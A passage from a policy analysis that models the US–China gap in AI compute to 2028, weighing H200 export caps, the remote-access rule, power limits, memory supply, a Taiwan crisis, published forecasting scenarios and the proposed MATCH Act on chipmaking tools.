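The January 2026 rule caps a supplier's exports of a chip to China at half the number it has shipped to American customers. As IFP points out, the cap applies to the total since the chip went on sale, so it would not allow a million H200s every year. IFP started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumed that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to American sites, which would let Nvidia export about 787,500. AMD could add some 30,000 MI325Xs. IFP puts the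 ceiling at a million chips in case American sales were higher than estimated.

The ceiling will not rise much, because Americans have nearly stopped buying these chips. Sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Washington would have to loosen the rule for China to buy a million H200s a year in 2027 and 2028.

IFP says a million H200s would have about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. That implies a Chinese output of only 250,000 H100e, while Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. IFP does not state its base figure, but it is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei could make 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with Chinese HBM, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e. The difference probably comes from the 339,000 H100e in Epoch AI's total that rely on stockpiled foreign memory and the 379,000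 from the 950PR, which needs no HBM. By Epoch AI's count, a million H200s would slightly more than double the computing power China gets from Huawei in 2026, whereas IFP's figure implies a fivefold increase.

McGuire considered much larger sales, of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that the first 3 million alone would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. In the stock model, all 7.5 million would lower the ratio to 16 to 1. McGuire wrote in December 2025, before the rule set a cap, and even his figure for 2026 is three times IFP's ceiling.

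Actual sales have been tiny by comparison. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the autumn quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). If Beijing now let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the American lead in 2028 would be 34 to 1 instead of 37 to 1.

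Exports could also leave American customers with fewer chips, because the H200 uses the same HBM as Nvidia's B200. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. At that rate, making two million H200s for China would delay about 3.4 million H100e of American computing power. This would be a serious delay for the companies waiting for the chips, but it would affect less than 2% of the American stock in 2028.

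### Whether the rental rule will hold

Because rental has such a large effect, the remote-access rule of November 2026 may matter more for 2028 than any decision about the H200. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a foreign company that rents the chips and supplies the trained model to a Chinese company. Without that provision, Chinese companies could have hired a middleman to train models for them.

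A court could still weaken the rule, since WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has authority over every part of it. The White House could also enforce it less strictly to avoid antagonizing Beijing. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)).

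Nvidia does not expect the rule to reduce its total revenue, because it has a backlog of orders from other customers. If Nvidia is right, the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will be used elsewhere, many of them in the United States.

### Electricity and grid connections

In the model, the United States can switch on every chip it buys, which may be the least realistic assumption. Colossus 2 runs about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that efficiency, the 204 million H100e that the United States adds over three years would need about 173 gigawatts (GW), excluding cooling, which is more than a third of the country's average electricity use.

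Newer chips will need less power for the same performance. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that held for every chip added in 2027 and 2028, the three-year total would be about 50 GW, equal to 40 sites the size of Colossus 2. Nvidia's figure may describe a favorable workload, so the true requirement is probably between the two totals. A chip can be ready within months of an order, but a power plant or a large grid connection often takes years.

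If power shortages left half of the chips added in 2027 and 2028 idle, the usable American stock would be 127 million H100e. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would then be 22 to 1 if China had only domestic memory, and 8 to 1 if rental were widespread. American companies could build some of the missing capacity abroad, which would preserve their lead if compute is counted by who owns it, but not if it is counted by where it is located.

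China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to use it. Even if all 5.8 million H100e were as inefficient as the Huawei chips at Horinger, they would need only about 12 GW. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big advantage in energy but expects the United States to find enough power through 2028, because energy demand depends on chip supply. It gives no figures for the American grid and says its conclusion would be weaker for the 2030s.

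### Capital spending

American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones in late 2025, McGuire reports, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Chinese companies also get less compute for their money. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls raise their compute costs by about 60%.

Together these figures suggest that China could afford to add about a fourteenth as much compute as the United States in 2027 (1 ÷ (9 × 1.6)), or 3.9 million H100e. In the stock model, Chinese factories supply only 0.9 million that year. Chinese companies would then have money for about four times as many chips as they can buy at home, which explains why smuggling and offshore rental are so attractive. McGuire likewise thinks that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips.

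The Chinese state could add its own money. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* says that private investment in AI is about 12 times as large in the United States as in China, but that a new Chinese state fund of about $138 billion will invest in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. More money could pay for memory factories, but few of those started in 2027 would produce much before 2029. The money would have more effect on the 2028 ratio if Chinese companies could spend it on foreign chips.

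### Memory supply and a Taiwan crisis

American buyers face a memory shortage too. IFP reports that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory in late 2025, and that neither Micron's nor SK Hynix's new HBM factories would reach mass production before 2027. Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers was about three times its capacity. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia starts from the expected supply of HBM, so it already accounts for the memory shortage, but further delays would lower it. If 2028 production only matched 2027's, the American stock would be 148 million H100e and the ratio 26 to 1.

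A war or blockade around Taiwan would do far more damage. TSMC's Arizona plant can make Blackwell dies, but TSMC packages almost all leading American AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. If shipments from Taiwan stopped at the start of 2028 and nothing replaced them, the United States would end the year with about 93 million H100e. China makes its AI chips at home, and if its factories kept running, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would drop to 16 to 1.

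Epoch AI nevertheless finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This figure measures damage to the whole economy, because Epoch AI traced chips of all kinds through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. China's factories put imported chips into many of the goods they make. A Taiwan crisis could therefore hurt China's economy more than the American one while still narrowing the gap in AI compute. But Chinese chipmakers buy foreign equipment and parts, and governments would probably cut off those sales in a war, so the fall to 16 to 1 is likely too large.

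### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the US government stops chip smuggling and offshore access, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and helps American companies block distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. American AI becomes the foundation of the world economy.

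In the second scenario, the government leaves those channels open or sells China more chips. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but Beijing puts them to use faster in industry and the military. Huawei and Alibaba build data centers across poorer countries, using older chips that China can spare because it gets American ones.

Since Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, policy has moved toward the first scenario. The US government has restricted remote access, American laboratories have made distillation harder, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. Beijing contributed by refusing most of those chips. Chinese models were still only about half a year behind in 2026, but most of these changes came too late in the year to affect that figure.

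A lead of 12 months is consistent with the stock model, but 24 months is much harder to explain. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, a ratio of 37 to 1 between training runs means a lag of about 16 months. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of 225 to 1, or 56 to 1 if growth were slower. Anthropic itself cites a study that puts the American advantage under tighter restrictions at only about 11 to 1, without saying for which year. It expects the rest of the lead to come from ending distillation and from American models speeding up research.

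The two scenarios also leave out an outcome that now looks quite possible, in which the controls work and Chinese companies still stay close. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, would find that less surprising than Anthropic would. Chinese models could also fall a year behind while Chinese industry gains more from them than American industry gains from better ones.

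### AI 2027 and "Why America Wins"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. In the scenario, China steals American algorithms and a finished model but never quite catches up. Some readers objected that this underrated China, and *Why America Wins* is a reply to them.

AI Futures Project argued that the most important comparison is how much compute each country gives its largest project. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. It assumed that China would start merging its AI companies' compute in 2026 and soon have 10% of the world total in a single national project, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20%. The United States would still have five times as much compute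 as China overall, but its largest project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's.

The forecast of the lag has been fairly accurate so far, but the reasons behind it have not. China had roughly 8 to 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips, and its companies still compete with one another. OpenAI, the leading American developer, used about 9%. AI Futures Project said that a list of more than 500 AI supercomputers confirmed its estimates of each country's share, but the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

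Concentrating its compute in one project would also help China much less by 2028. In the stock model, China has 2% of the world's compute by then with domestic memory only, or 6% with widespread rental. If China gave two-thirds of its compute to one project, an American company with 15% of the world total would still have 11 times as much as that project in the first case and four times as much in the second.

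AI Futures Project also answers the objection that China has more researchers. It thinks algorithms leak too easily for either country to stay far ahead on ideas, and that a shortage of compute for experiments limits what extra researchers can do. In its model of automated research, increasing the pool of top talent a thousandfold speeds up progress only 25-fold, a figure nobody can test yet. If that is right, doubling or quadrupling the number of human researchers would make little difference.

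The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* also criticizes *AI 2027* for almost ignoring Chinese chip production in its compute forecast. It argues that systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could rival Nvidia's within one to three years if cost did not matter and everything worked. The criticism of the forecast is fair, but a good design helps little if Huawei can build only a few systems. McGuire calculated that even with very high chip output, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks. Another reader was surprised that the scenario did not include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

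AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on when AI starts to speed up its own development. The group expects this in 2027 or 2028, while China is still short of chips. If it happens in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position. The group thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips on its own by the early 2030s under weak controls, or by the late 2030s under strict ones.

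### Do controls widen the gap or speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that H200 sales should be allowed because shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took a similar view in January 2026, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped giving China access to the H200 but not Blackwell would slow its effort to replace American chips.

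The controls have brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for the 950PR (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). But $12 billion is about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. Huawei is also limited by its supply of HBM rather than by demand, so additional orders raise its prices and profits well before they raise its output.

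Anthropic makes a different objection, that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency with or without American chips. It was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, through the Made in China 2025 program and a national semiconductor fund. Its later conduct also supports this argument. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese regulators considered tying import permits to purchases of domestic chips, and later blocked most imports. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips. That became harder to believe once Beijing restricted the H200 as well, although it may still have been hoping for Blackwell.

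If Beijing limits imports to protect Huawei's market, American chip sales will do little to slow Huawei, but they would still give Chinese AI companies more compute. Those companies want American chips, and Blablová and Rahman expect them to prefer Western ones for training for at least the next few years. The interests of China's AI developers and its chipmakers conflict, and so far Beijing has mostly sided with the chipmakers.

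Much of the disagreement is about timing. Up to 2028, the controls almost certainly widen the gap, because Chinese factories cannot expand fast enough to replace what China cannot buy. In the 2030s, the experience and profits that Chinese suppliers are gaining now could make them stronger than they would have been in an open market. A policymaker who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2030 therefore has more reason to favor strict controls than one who expects them in 2040.

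### The MATCH Act

The arguments for and against controls are more evenly balanced for chipmaking equipment, because restrictions on machines affect both China's future output and its incentive to build its own machines. The MATCH Act would give the US government 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. After that, the Commerce Department might have to restrict foreign suppliers directly. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the bill covers immersion DUV machines, as well as repairs, software updates and technical support at designated Chinese factories.

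Supporters want to stop SMIC from making AI chips with older DUV machines. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese chipmakers own at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. Industry insiders told the paper that only about 40% of the advanced chips SMIC makes with them work, compared with the usual 80%. The ban on servicing could reduce SMIC's output sooner than the ban on sales, because the machines it already owns would break down more often and produce fewer good chips.

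ASML and the Dutch government oppose the bill. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. ASML would lose money under the bill, but other evidence supports his argument. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, a Chinese company could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and a broad ban would stop it from expanding that production.

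The bill would have a modest effect on the 2028 ratio. Huawei is short of memory more than logic, so the effect depends mainly on whether the restrictions would slow CXMT, which makes most of China's HBM. If the restrictions halved the 2028 output of chips with Chinese HBM, China's stock would be about 5 million H100e instead of 5.8 million, and the American lead would be 43 to 1 instead of 37 to 1. Both the effect and any benefit to Chinese toolmakers would be larger after 2028, when China expects to have many more memory factories.

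The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances were good because congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense act. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century. The Trump administration had given technical advice on the bill but had not endorsed it as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the president signed the bill before the end of the year, the deadline for allies would fall in late spring 2027, or in late summer with the extension. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on November 25 that his government was working to stop the bill from passing.
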